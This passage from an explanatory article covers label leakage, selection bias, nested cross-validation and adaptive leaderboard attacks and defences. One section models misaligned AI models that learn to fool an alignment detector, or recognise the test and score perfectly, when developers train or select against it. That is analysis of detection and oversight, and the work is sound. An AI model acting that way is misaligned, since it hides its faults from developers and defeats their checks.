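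With several postcodes, the values can overlap. A second postcode with two relapses among five patients would have values of 0.25 and 0.5, so 0.5 would mean "relapsed" in one postcode and "did not relapse" in the other. A tree can still tell the two postcodes apart if another column, such as distance from the hospital, differs between them.

Ordinary training can produce this exploit, whereas the negative-mean rule has to be contrived. A tree chooses its splits to reduce training error, and here splitting on the leaked column reduces it to zero. If the data also include a blood test that is right for 90 per cent of new patients, the tree never uses it, because there is no training error left to remove. A new patient from the postcode has no label to leave out, so the encoding is the plain mean, 3/5 = 0.6. This is below 0.625, so the tree predicts a relapse for every new patient from that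 postcode.

### When validation misses the damage

Whether validation detects this failure depends on when the encoding happens. Suppose 100 patients all belong to one category and their labels are coin flips, 52 of which came up "yes". If an analyst encodes all 100 before splitting, every "yes" patient gets 51/99, or about 0.515, and every "no" patient gets 52/99, or about 0.525. A tree trained on 80 of them learns to split between these values. The 20 held-out patients' values reveal their labels in the same way, so the tree gets all 20 right and the validation score is 100 per cent.

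If the analyst instead splits first and encodes only the 80 training patients, 42 of whom are "yes", the training values are 41/79 (0.519) and 42/79 (0.532). The tree splits halfway between them, at about 0.5253. The held-out patients' labels play no part in the encoding, so all 20 get the plain mean of 42/80, or 0.525. This is just below the split, so the tree predicts "yes" for everyone and is right for 10 of the 20. Moving the encoding inside the fold makes the score accurate, but the tree is just as useless as before.

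### Why shrinking the encoding doesn't help

Regularisation seems a natural remedy, and analysts often shrink each category's mean towards an overall value p. For ordinary target encoding of a category with one member, the shrunken value is

(y + ap)/(1 + a)

where a sets the amount of shrinkage. Prokhorenkova and colleagues point out that a single split still recovers every label when each training patient has a category of their own. With p = 0.5 and a = 9, for instance, the values are 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0 and 1. They are closer together but in the same order, and a tree's splits depend only on the order.

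A linear model can undo the shrinkage too, by giving the column a larger coefficient. Win-Vector Blog's *When Cross-Validation is More Powerful than Regularization* demonstrates this with 245 training examples and two categorical inputs. One has 10 categories and affects the label, while the other has 100 and is irrelevant. The post encodes both by their category means and fits a linear model to the encoded values. It then tests the model on new data by measuring R², the share of the labels' variance that the predictions explain.

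| Encoding | Coefficient on the irrelevant input | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain category means | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Shrunken category means | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Means from other folds | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Shrinking the means helped a little, but the linear model put a larger coefficient on the irrelevant input, which partly undid the shrinkage. Computing each example's encoding from the labels in other folds removed most of that coefficient and gave twice the R² of the plain version.

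### Cross-fitting and stacking

That last method is called cross-fitting. It applies whenever the output of one fitted model becomes an input to another:

1. Divide the training examples into k folds.
2. For each fold, fit the first model to the other folds and use it to predict the examples in this one.
3. Train the second model on these out-of-fold predictions.
4. Refit the first model to all the training examples, to supply inputs for new cases.

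For target encoding, the first model is the table of category means. Members of a category in the same fold now get the same value, so the column no longer separates their individual labels. It still contains some information about the total number of "yes" labels in each fold. Suppose the 52 "yes" labels among the 100 coin-flip patients fall into five folds as 12, 9, 11, 8 and 12. The folds with fewer "yes" labels get higher encoded values, and a single split on those values matches 58 per cent of the training labels, compared with 52 per cent from always answering "yes" and 100 per cent under leave-one-out encoding.

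Stacking, which Wolpert introduced in 1992, uses cross-fitting to combine several models. Another model, the combiner, learns how much weight to give each of them. If it trained on their predictions for their own training examples, a lookup table would appear perfect and get all the weight. Out-of-fold predictions show that the table is useless when the labels are coin flips.

But leave-one-out is a bad choice for producing those predictions. Suppose one of the models to be combined just predicts the mean of its training labels. For the ten patients with five labels of each class, its leave-one-out prediction is z = (5 − y)/9. A least-squares combiner can recover every label exactly, as

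y = 5 − 9z

For every new patient z is 0.5, so the combiner predicts 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. This is the negative-mean rule again, but now an ordinary method learns it by minimising its training error.

A ridge penalty on the combiner can block this, depending on the scale of the column. The squared deviations of the ten values of z from their mean add up to only 0.031, so ridge regression with λ = 1 keeps 0.031/1.031, or 3 per cent, of the leaked pattern. If the analyst first rescales the column to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, the sum becomes 10 and ridge regression keeps 91 per cent. Forbidding negative weights is more reliable in this example, because the combiner can exploit the mean only by giving it a negative weight.

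### Ordered encoding

CatBoost, the software that Prokhorenkova and colleagues describe, instead puts the training examples in a random order and encodes each one using only the labels of earlier examples in the same category, plus a shrinkage term. It encodes new cases using all the training labels. Unlike a method that reserves half the data for computing the category means, this leaves every example available for training the model.

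The labels of the five patients, three of whom relapsed, can appear in ten orders. With p = 0.5 and a = 1, a patient preceded by k members of the category, s of whom relapsed, is encoded as (s + 0.5)/(k + 1). If the order is no, no, yes, yes, yes, the values are 0.5, 0.25, 0.17, 0.375 and 0.5, and no single split does better than predicting a relapse for everyone. In two of the ten orders, one split happens to separate the classes perfectly, whereas under leave-one-out encoding one split does so in all ten.

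The first few patients in the order get very noisy values, because there are few earlier labels to average. CatBoost therefore uses different random orders at different stages of training.

Prokhorenkova and colleagues found a related bias in gradient boosting, the method that CatBoost implements. Gradient boosting builds a series of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Those errors come from the same labels that trained the earlier trees, so they differ systematically from the errors on new cases. They calculate the bias for two independent yes-or-no inputs with y = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where the first tree uses x₁ and the second uses x₂. If both trees use the same n examples, the estimated effect of x₂ is too small on average by a fraction 1/(n − 1), apart from a negligible term. With 101 examples that is 1 per cent. If each tree has its own independent sample, the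 bias practically disappears.

Ordered boosting approximates the effect of fresh samples by computing each example's error from a model trained only on earlier examples. Doing this exactly would require a separate model for each example, so CatBoost uses an approximation that needs less computation.

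## Choosing models by their validation scores

Validation labels can influence the choice of a model even if the learner has no access to them, because someone keeps the model with the best validation score. The scores depend partly on noise in the validation labels, so the choice does too. The predictor is therefore no longer fixed before anyone uses those labels.

### The best of 100 coin-flip predictors

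Suppose 1,000 validation patients have coin-flip labels, and each of 100 predictors answers by tossing a coin of its own. A predictor's accuracy varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best predictor should score about

50 + 2.51 × 1.58 = 54.0 per cent

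The model with the highest validation score is right half the time on new patients. Each of the 100 validation scores is an unbiased estimate on its own, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest.

This selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that for k predictors fixed in advance and n validation examples, the lowest validation error is on average at most

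√(ln(2k) / (2n))

below the lowest population error. Here that is 5.1 points, compared with the 4.0 expected. With 10,000 coin-flip predictors the best would still score only about 56.1 per cent. The 95 per cent Hoeffding margin also widens only moderately, from 4.3 points for one predictor to 6.4 points if it has to hold for all 100 at once.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, explain why some bias is almost inevitable. If K settings are equally good, and their error estimates are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the lowest estimate is below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is 99.9 per cent for ten settings. Estimates for similar values of λ are not independent, because the resulting models make mostly the same mistakes. Tuning a single penalty therefore usually inflates the score less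 than trying the same number of unrelated models.

Selection can also pick the wrong model. If one of the 100 predictors has a true accuracy of 53 per cent and the rest perform at chance, the better one gets the highest score only about 29 per cent of the time. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) note that this problem affects any selection criterion computed from a finite sample, including criteria that use no held-out data, such as theoretical bounds on the error.

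### When a higher validation error is the better choice

Ng (1997) warns in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* that when the validation labels are noisy and there are many candidates, a predictor with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest.

Suppose a clerk has mistyped the labels of ten out of 100 validation patients. A randomised learner runs 1,000 times. In 500 runs it finds the true rule, and in the other 500 it finds rules that each differ from the true one for a random 5 per cent of patients. The true rule makes exactly ten validation errors, one for each mistyped label. A flawed rule can make fewer only if it matches some of the mistyped labels. Each flawed rule has about a 0.9 per cent chance of making fewer errors, so the chance that at least one of the 500 does is 99 per cent. Picking the lowest validation error therefore almost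 always selects a flawed rule. About 515 runs produce a rule with exactly ten errors, and 500 of those runs found the true rule, so picking one of them at random would be right 97 per cent of the time.

In practice nobody knows in advance that ten is the right number of errors. Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, uses a fast form of leave-one-out on the validation data to set how far above the lowest error the chosen model should be. In the one domain he tested, it consistently beat picking the model with the lowest error, even with reasonably large validation sets.

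Another approach is to add a second criterion that doesn't depend on lucky scores. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright, 2025) chooses the settings that minimise a weighted sum of the cross-validation error and a measure of how much the fitted model depends on individual training examples. On 13 regression datasets, this lowered the average squared error on test data by 5.6 per cent for sparse linear models and 6.8 per cent for decision trees. In a simplified ridge regression problem, the gain was greatest when the signal was weak compared with the noise.

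### Nested cross-validation

A fresh test set gives an unbiased score for the chosen model, but small studies often can't spare one. Nested cross-validation instead treats the whole selection process as part of the learner and cross-validates that. With 100 patients and 20 values of λ:

1. Divide the patients into five outer folds of 20 and put the first one aside.
2. Run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the other 80 patients, in inner folds of 16, for every value of λ.
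3. Pick the λ with the lowest inner error and train a model with it on all 80.
4. Predict the 20 patients in the outer fold and record the losses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other outer folds, choosing λ afresh each time.
6. Average the 100 outer losses.

To get the model for actual use, one runs the selection again on all 100 patients. *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction* points out that different outer folds may yield different values of λ. The final average is therefore an estimate for the procedure that chooses λ, not for any one value. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the method back to Stone, who called it the cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice.

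Varma and Simon measured how far the lowest cross-validation error can fall below the true error. They simulated datasets of 40 tissue samples, 20 from each class, with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the class. They tuned a classifier on each dataset by ten-fold cross-validation and recorded its lowest error. Over at least 1,000 datasets, this averaged 37.8 per cent, although the true error was 50 per cent. The best of ten independent coin-flip predictors would be expected to have about the same error on 40 examples. Nested cross-validation gave an average of 54.2 per cent.

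Varma and Simon used leave-one-out for the outer loop, and its class-balance leak is a likelier cause of the excess over 50 per cent than the one they give, which is training on 39 samples instead of 40. The number of training samples makes no difference on data with no pattern, where every classifier has an error of 50 per cent.

Cory-Wright found that, on real data, an outer loop moved the error estimate for decision trees from 10.3 per cent below the test error to 0.2 per cent above it. According to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, leave-one-out in the inner loop tends to choose models that are too complex, while holding out too many examples can lead to models that are too simple. The size of the inner validation set thus acts like a regularisation setting.

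The main cost is computation. The number of models to train is

outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1)

which is 505 in the example above. *Model validation in machine learning* works through a search over five settings with four values each, which makes 1,024 combinations. With ten outer and five inner folds, that requires 51,210 models. Trying 100 random combinations in each outer fold reduces this to 5,010. Dropping combinations because they did badly in the outer folds would also save time, but it would bring back the selection bias.

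Nested cross-validation leaves several problems unsolved:

- It doesn't improve the choice of model. The inner loop can still pick a flawed rule that matches the clerk's mistakes, and the outer loop only gives a more honest estimate of how well such choices turn out.
- It covers only the choices repeated inside the outer loop. If an analyst runs nested cross-validation on ten different procedures and reports the best result, that result is again the best of ten noisy scores.
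- *Model validation in machine learning* adds that it can't repair wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample of patients, or outer folds that split one patient's records.

### How scores leak the labels

In adaptive reuse, people use earlier scores to decide what to try next, whereas the candidates discussed so far could all have been listed before anyone saw a score. Leaderboards are a typical case. On Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, participants submit predicted labels for a test set, see their score on part of it and submit again.

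The margin for 100 fixed predictors comes from adding up 100 small probabilities of a misleading score. With adaptive reuse, the sum must cover every predictor the analyst might have submitted after any possible sequence of scores. A score on 1,000 yes-or-no labels can take 1,001 values, so the number of possible sequences grows quickly and the sum soon becomes too large to give a useful bound.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows the danger is real. A slightly stronger version works like this:

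1. Submit k random lists of labels and record their scores.
2. In every list that scored below 50 per cent, reverse all the answers, so that a score of 48 per cent becomes 52.
3. For each patient, take the answer that most of the lists now give, and submit the result.

With 1,000 lists and 1,000 labels, the average list is right 51.26 per cent of the time after step 2. A majority of 1,000 independent votes, each right with that probability, is right about 79 per cent of the time. On fresh labels, the final list is right half the time. Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that scored below half instead of reversing them, which leaves about 500 votes and a majority that is right 71 per cent of the time.

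The expected scores on 1,000 coin-flip labels show how much difference the last, adaptive submission makes:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 99.4% | 50% |

The best single list gains accuracy in proportion to √(ln k / n), whereas the majority vote gains accuracy in proportion to √(k/n) until it nears 100 per cent. The attack uses no inputs and trains no model, so all its information about the labels comes from the scores.

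Rounding the scores doesn't help much. If a leaderboard shows exact scores, an attacker can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals all 1,000 labels in 1,001 submissions. Coarser rounding prevents this, but Blum and Hardt prove that the majority vote still gains in proportion to √(k/n) as long as the reported scores are within 1/√n (3.2 points for 1,000 labels) of the exact ones. When they wrote, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places.

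### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to publish less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps a record of the lowest error so far and requires each improvement to exceed a step size η:

1. Compute the new submission's error on the hidden labels.
2. If it is lower than the record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, make it the new record and publish it.
3. Otherwise publish the old record again.

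A participant whose submission falls short learns only that it didn't clearly beat the record. In the attack above, this leaves very little information for the majority vote. The t-th random list beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/t, so even without a minimum step, 1,000 lists set only about 7.5 records on average.

The guarantee covers any strategy, however adaptive. With high probability, the published record stays within a constant times

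(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the lowest population error among the submissions so far. The proof works by counting. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the record can fall by η at most about 1/η times. To reconstruct the entire exchange, one needs only the rounds in which the record fell and the new values. This leaves few enough possible exchanges to add up the probabilities of a misleading score, as for predictors fixed in advance.

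These guarantees are still weak for test sets of ordinary size. For 1,000 submissions and 95 per cent confidence, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 36 percentage points with 1,000 labels and about 3.5 points with a million. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below a constant times √(ln k / n) for k submissions and n labels, even if the participants fix all their submissions in advance.

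A suitable η is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't need it. This version publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They have no proof for this version, but it withstood the majority-vote attack in a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels. When they used it to rerun a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the ranking barely changed.

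The guarantee applies to one record. If every team has its own record and someone opens many accounts, each account can extract information separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error within ε. Keeping a record for each place in the ranking instead of for each team avoids this.

### Thresholdout

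The Ladder answers only one question, how good the best submission is. During development, people ask many others, such as whether a certain blood measurement really correlates with relapse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed Thresholdout for this purpose. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can consult the held-out set only through the algorithm. Each query asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm has a threshold T and a budget B:

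1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus a little random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise return the held-out average plus random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

If the training results are close to the held-out results, the analyst learns only that they are. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out average with random noise added. Both responses satisfy differential privacy, so no single held-out example has much influence on the answers, and the analyst can't gradually fit the noise in its label. Differential privacy also limits each example's total influence over a long series of adaptive steps. Ordinary stability, as in Bousquet and Elisseeff's bounds, doesn't guarantee this, because a series of stable steps can be unstable as a whole.

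Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the answers to m adaptive queries are within τ of the population averages until the training average has been seriously wrong B times. The number of held-out examples this requires is proportional to

(ln m / τ²) × B

and for large B they can replace the factor B by roughly √B. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit. The constants are again large. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 10 points and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 17 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say that its settings aren't meant for direct use.

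The experiment tested looser settings on 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The simulated analyst follows a common routine. She keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in both sets. From these, she takes up to 500 with the largest training correlations and uses their vote to predict the label.

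With an ordinary held-out set, the resulting classifier scored over 63 per cent on both sets, so the held-out score seemed to confirm the training score, but the true accuracy was 50 per cent. The held-out score is too high because about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the check by luck, with an average held-out correlation of about 0.015. Their combined vote has a mean of about 7.6 in the right direction and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, so it is right 63 per cent of the time on the held-out data. The analyst carried out the same majority-vote attack while trying to validate her results.

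When the analyst queried the held-out set through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was close to the true accuracy. Chance correlations in the training and held-out sets rarely differ by more than 0.04, so most of her checks returned the training value and revealed almost nothing about the held-out labels. The final classifier then did well only on the training set, and Thresholdout's output showed the gap. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were weakly but truly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

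### Leaderboards with several criteria

Blum and Hardt suggested that the Ladder might also explain why reusing a test set is sometimes harmless even without a special algorithm. Researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when models can be ranked by several criteria. Suppose three models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. Under equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1, and the third does not improve on the second. If only the second task counts, the third model beats the second by 0.3. A leaderboard that lets users choose the weights has to publish all three results.

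Allouah and Duchi count how many models can take the lead in turn, each by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting of the criteria. The limit is about 1/γ with one criterion, but it grows exponentially with d if users may weight d criteria freely. This gives an attacker many chances to learn about the hidden data. She can build a series of submissions, each guaranteed to lead under some weighting, and make each one's error depend slightly on the answer to a question about the hidden examples. Because each submission leads, the leaderboard has to publish its score, which reveals the answer.

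For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the smallest test set that suffices for k adaptive submissions is of the order of

- log k, if the number of criteria is fixed
- √k, if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k

Going from 10,000 to a million submissions multiplies log k by 1.5 but √k by 10. Both rates assume the best possible algorithm. If the leaderboard publishes exact scores, the majority-vote attack makes the required test set grow in proportion to k. The √k rate holds even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner, without scores. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, it takes on the order of k criteria to reach √k, not log k.

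They then attacked archived results from four test suites for language models. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends every question to one of two existing models. They drew thousands of routers at random and combined the promising ones by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback publishes only new records in the overall score, while Pareto feedback publishes a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. In each of 250 trials, they split the questions into a set the attacker could query repeatedly and a held-out set.

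The gap in the table is the 90th percentile across trials of each trial's largest difference between the best published error and the best error on the held-back questions. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones.

| Test suite | Criteria | Gap in points, Pareto | Gap in points, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
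|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

The attackers made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. No final router ranked first on the held-back questions in any trial. On HELM Lite, about 13,000 random routers per trial had their results published under Pareto feedback, but almost none did under scalar feedback.

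Leaked information can't be the main reason for the high scalar rate on LiveBench, because that feedback covered only about two random routers per trial. The routers combined two strong models, including the top-ranked one, and the reused part had only 204 questions, so a little luck was enough to put a router first.

Requiring a clear margin reduces false winners, but less with several scores than with one. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8 per cent with scalar feedback but only to 67 per cent with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced them further but also began to hide real improvements. Allouah and Duchi also give an algorithm, the Frontier Ladder, that publishes a noisy version of a model's scores only if the model clearly improves on earlier models under some permitted weighting. It achieves the log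 k rate for a fixed number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi used deliberate attacks, and they leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

### Selecting on a signal and training on it

Developers can use a test of a model's behaviour either to decide which finished models to keep or as part of the training objective. Suppose an AI company has many ideas for training an aligned model, one that reliably does what its developers intend, but only 10 per cent of the resulting models are aligned. A detector passes 90 per cent of the aligned models and 10 per cent of the misaligned ones.

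If the company trains models with randomly chosen ideas and keeps the first one that passes, the probability that this model is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent

On average it has to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

If the company instead adds a penalty for failing the detector to the training loss, training adjusts the model until it passes. If a small change to the weights could turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes, training will probably find that change, because it is easier than making the model aligned. Almost every model then passes, but the share of aligned models stays near 10 per cent, so the detector is no longer useful.

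The effect of training on a detector's signal depends on how easy the detector is to fool. If becoming aligned were the easiest way for a model to pass, training on the signal would raise the share of aligned models, and avoiding it would discard useful information. Selecting models with the detector helps little if the detector is weak. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and the detector passes them only twice as often as misaligned ones, selection raises the share to about 2 per cent. Selection also needs alignment ideas that succeed or fail somewhat independently, because testing more models doesn't help if every idea fails for the same reason.

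A more basic objection is that repeated selection also optimises. Developers don't draw ideas at random until one works. They look at which models passed and try variations on them, which is adaptive reuse of the detector. Some of those variations will make misaligned models better at passing. If q is the share of misaligned models that pass, the probability that a passing model is aligned is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9q)

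It falls from 50 per cent at q = 0.1 to 25 per cent at q = 0.3, and is back to the original 10 per cent at q = 0.9.

Keeping the highest-scoring model is riskier than keeping the first one that passes. Suppose one model in 1,000 is misaligned, recognises the test and gets a perfect score, and that no other model scores as high. Suppose also that these misaligned models make up 0.5 per cent of those that pass. A company that keeps the first passing model then has a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing a misaligned one, but a company that trains 5,000 models and keeps the highest scorer has a 99 per cent chance.

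Selecting a model still uses far less information from the detector than training on its signal does. A company that trains six models and learns only whether each one passed receives at most six bits, whereas training can adjust every weight towards a pass at every step. A second detector would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If both had the same error rates, 90 per cent of the models that passed both would be aligned, but the company would have to train about 11 models to find one that passed both.

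## How much reused validation data mislead in practice

The majority-vote attack and the Ladder's loose guarantees concern the worst case. Most people who reuse a validation set aren't attacking it, and several groups have measured how misleading the scores become in ordinary use.

Selection bias is large when samples are small. In Varma and Simon's simulations with 40 tissue samples, the lowest cross-validation error of a tuned classifier averaged about 12 points below the true error. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites Cawley and Talbot's related warning that over-optimising a noisy selection criterion can matter as much as the choice between learning algorithms. A comparison of two algorithms could then depend on which one the experimenters tuned harder.

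For independent candidates, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If a search's best score is 12 points too high on 40 examples, it would be about 0.8 points too high on 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

After researchers had reused the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new ones by following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy on the new images was lower by 3 to 15 per cent for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent for ImageNet.

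A model that led only because it fitted noise in the old labels should lose its lead on new images, but the leads largely survived. The ranking of the models stayed the same, and accuracy on the new images was close to a linear function of accuracy on the old ones. Fregonara and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop in accuracy to differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting to the old test sets.

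A stable ranking can't rule out every kind of overfitting, because reuse could have inflated all the scores by the same amount. Fregonara and colleagues later observed roughly this pattern when they tuned models on test data, but the inflation on CIFAR-10 was below 0.2 points, far too small to explain the drops that Recht and colleagues found.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the public leaderboards of more than 100 Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which use separate test data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most of this reassuring evidence concerns classification, but Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Liao and colleagues which suggests that overfitting may be worse for regression.

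Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied how tuning hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training such as λ or the learning rate, can itself cause overfitting, which they call "overtuning". According to a summary by Bertran and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues' large reanalysis of tuning experiments found that overtuning was common and usually mild, but that the chosen setting sometimes generalised worse than a simple default or the first setting tried.

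### Tuning on the test set with 36,000 models

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning hyperparameters directly on the test set, which they point out already happens. ImageNet's official test labels are hidden, so researchers usually report accuracy on its validation images, and the standard example code for the PyTorch library keeps the version of the model that scores best on those images.

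Each of their runs had four steps:

1. Draw a new random split into training, validation and test data.
2. Train 30 models of one design, each with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Pick the model with the best validation accuracy, and separately the one with the best test accuracy.
4. Subtract the first model's test accuracy from the second's.

They did this 30 times for each of eight designs on each of five benchmarks, for a total of 36,000 models. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, a small artificial dataset called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks, including MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The difference in step 4 can't be negative, because the second model has the highest test accuracy of the 30. The table gives the range across the eight designs for three of the benchmarks.

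| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set, in points | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

The gain was statistically significant for every design on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 cases in the table it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The eight designs ranked the same under both ways of tuning on CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D. On MRPC, two adjacent designs swapped places, but the difference between them was much smaller than the variation between runs.

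A gain smaller than the run-to-run noise can still mislead, because averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise but not the gain. The average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.18 times the run-to-run standard deviation, so a gain of half a standard deviation would stand out clearly.

The ranking also holds only if everyone tunes the same way. On MNIST-1D, the third-best design reached 64.75 per cent when tuned on the test set, compared with 64.59 per cent for the best design when tuned on validation data. A research group that tunes on the test set could therefore rank above two better designs from groups that don't. Fregonara and colleagues accept that such comparisons favour the test-tuned model, and want authors to disclose the practice.

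Some of the gain could in principle be real, since test labels also carry information about which model is better. To check this on CIFAR-10, they tested the chosen models on 2,000 of the new images collected by Recht and colleagues. The test-tuned and validation-tuned models differed by no more than the noise between runs. This gives no sign of a real improvement, but the check is too coarse to show where a gain of about 0.1 points came from.

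The experiment covers only single rounds of random search. A person or program that uses earlier scores to choose the next setting could overfit more, and so could a research community that reports its best results on one test set for years. But a larger search made little difference. When Fregonara and colleagues repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 settings per run and larger splits, 53 per cent of the runs showed no gain, compared with 57 per cent before.

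### Similar models make similar mistakes

One explanation for these small effects is that the candidates resemble each other. Suppose that on a share d of all cases, one of two models is right and the other wrong. On n test examples, the difference between their scores then varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most

√(d/n)

Two coin-flip predictors differ on half the examples, so d is 0.5, which gives 0.71 points on 10,000 examples. For two image classifiers that differ on 3 per cent of the images, the figure is 0.17 points, so chance is unlikely to put the worse one ahead.

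Mania and colleagues (2019) argued that models in practice often make very similar predictions, and they proved bounds on overfitting that tighten as the predictions become more similar. Fregonara and colleagues found something related within a single search. In nearly all the runs with no gain, the same model scored best on both validation and test data, because one setting was clearly the best. On the small language tasks, the scores were noisier, the same model came out best on both sets less often, and the gains were larger relative to the noise.

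Having many classes may also help. Bertran and colleagues cite 2019 work by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showing that it can limit how much anyone gains from reusing a test set. A random guess among 1,000 classes is seldom right, so the scores of random guesses give an attacker less information.

### Strategies with short descriptions

Bertran and colleagues tested a different explanation. A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores but often keeps only a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. That list is too short to encode much of the noise in thousands of validation labels.

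To turn this into a bound, fix a list of possible messages before anyone consults the validation labels. Also fix a procedure that turns each message into a predictor using only the training data. However someone later chooses the message, the result is one of |M| predictors that were already determined, where |M| is the number of messages on the list. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

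|validation error − population error| ≤ √(ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n))

This formula doesn't include the number of scores the researcher looked at, so its result is the same whether the message came from ten experiments or ten thousand.

This is hard to test with people, because a researcher can't forget the validation results before trying to reproduce a model from a short note. An AI agent can start fresh with only its prompt. Bertran and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus play three roles. An explorer repeatedly edited a training program and saw each model's validation score. A compressor summarised the explorer's best strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reproducer then built a model from that summary and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or any validation results.

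They ran this on eight tasks, including census data, images, language modelling and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Whenever an explorer set a new best validation score, they tested whether a reproducer could match it. With a 32-token prompt, the reproducers matched 38 of 41 such checkpoints, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With a 64-token prompt, they also matched 38.

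One language model had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. Its strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at eight, when the summary was too short to include the batch size and two details of the architecture. With an empty prompt, reproducers did about as well as the explorers' first attempts. The short prompts therefore conveyed what the explorers had learned, and Claude's general knowledge couldn't replace them.

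A reproducer counted as matching an explorer if the explorer's result was no more than 5 per cent better in relative terms, so an accuracy of 89.5 per cent would match one of 94 per cent. This test is far too coarse to detect the 0.1 points that Fregonara and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. A third set of examples, which no agent ever saw, provides more direct evidence. The explorers' results on it stayed close to their validation results throughout, on all eight tasks.

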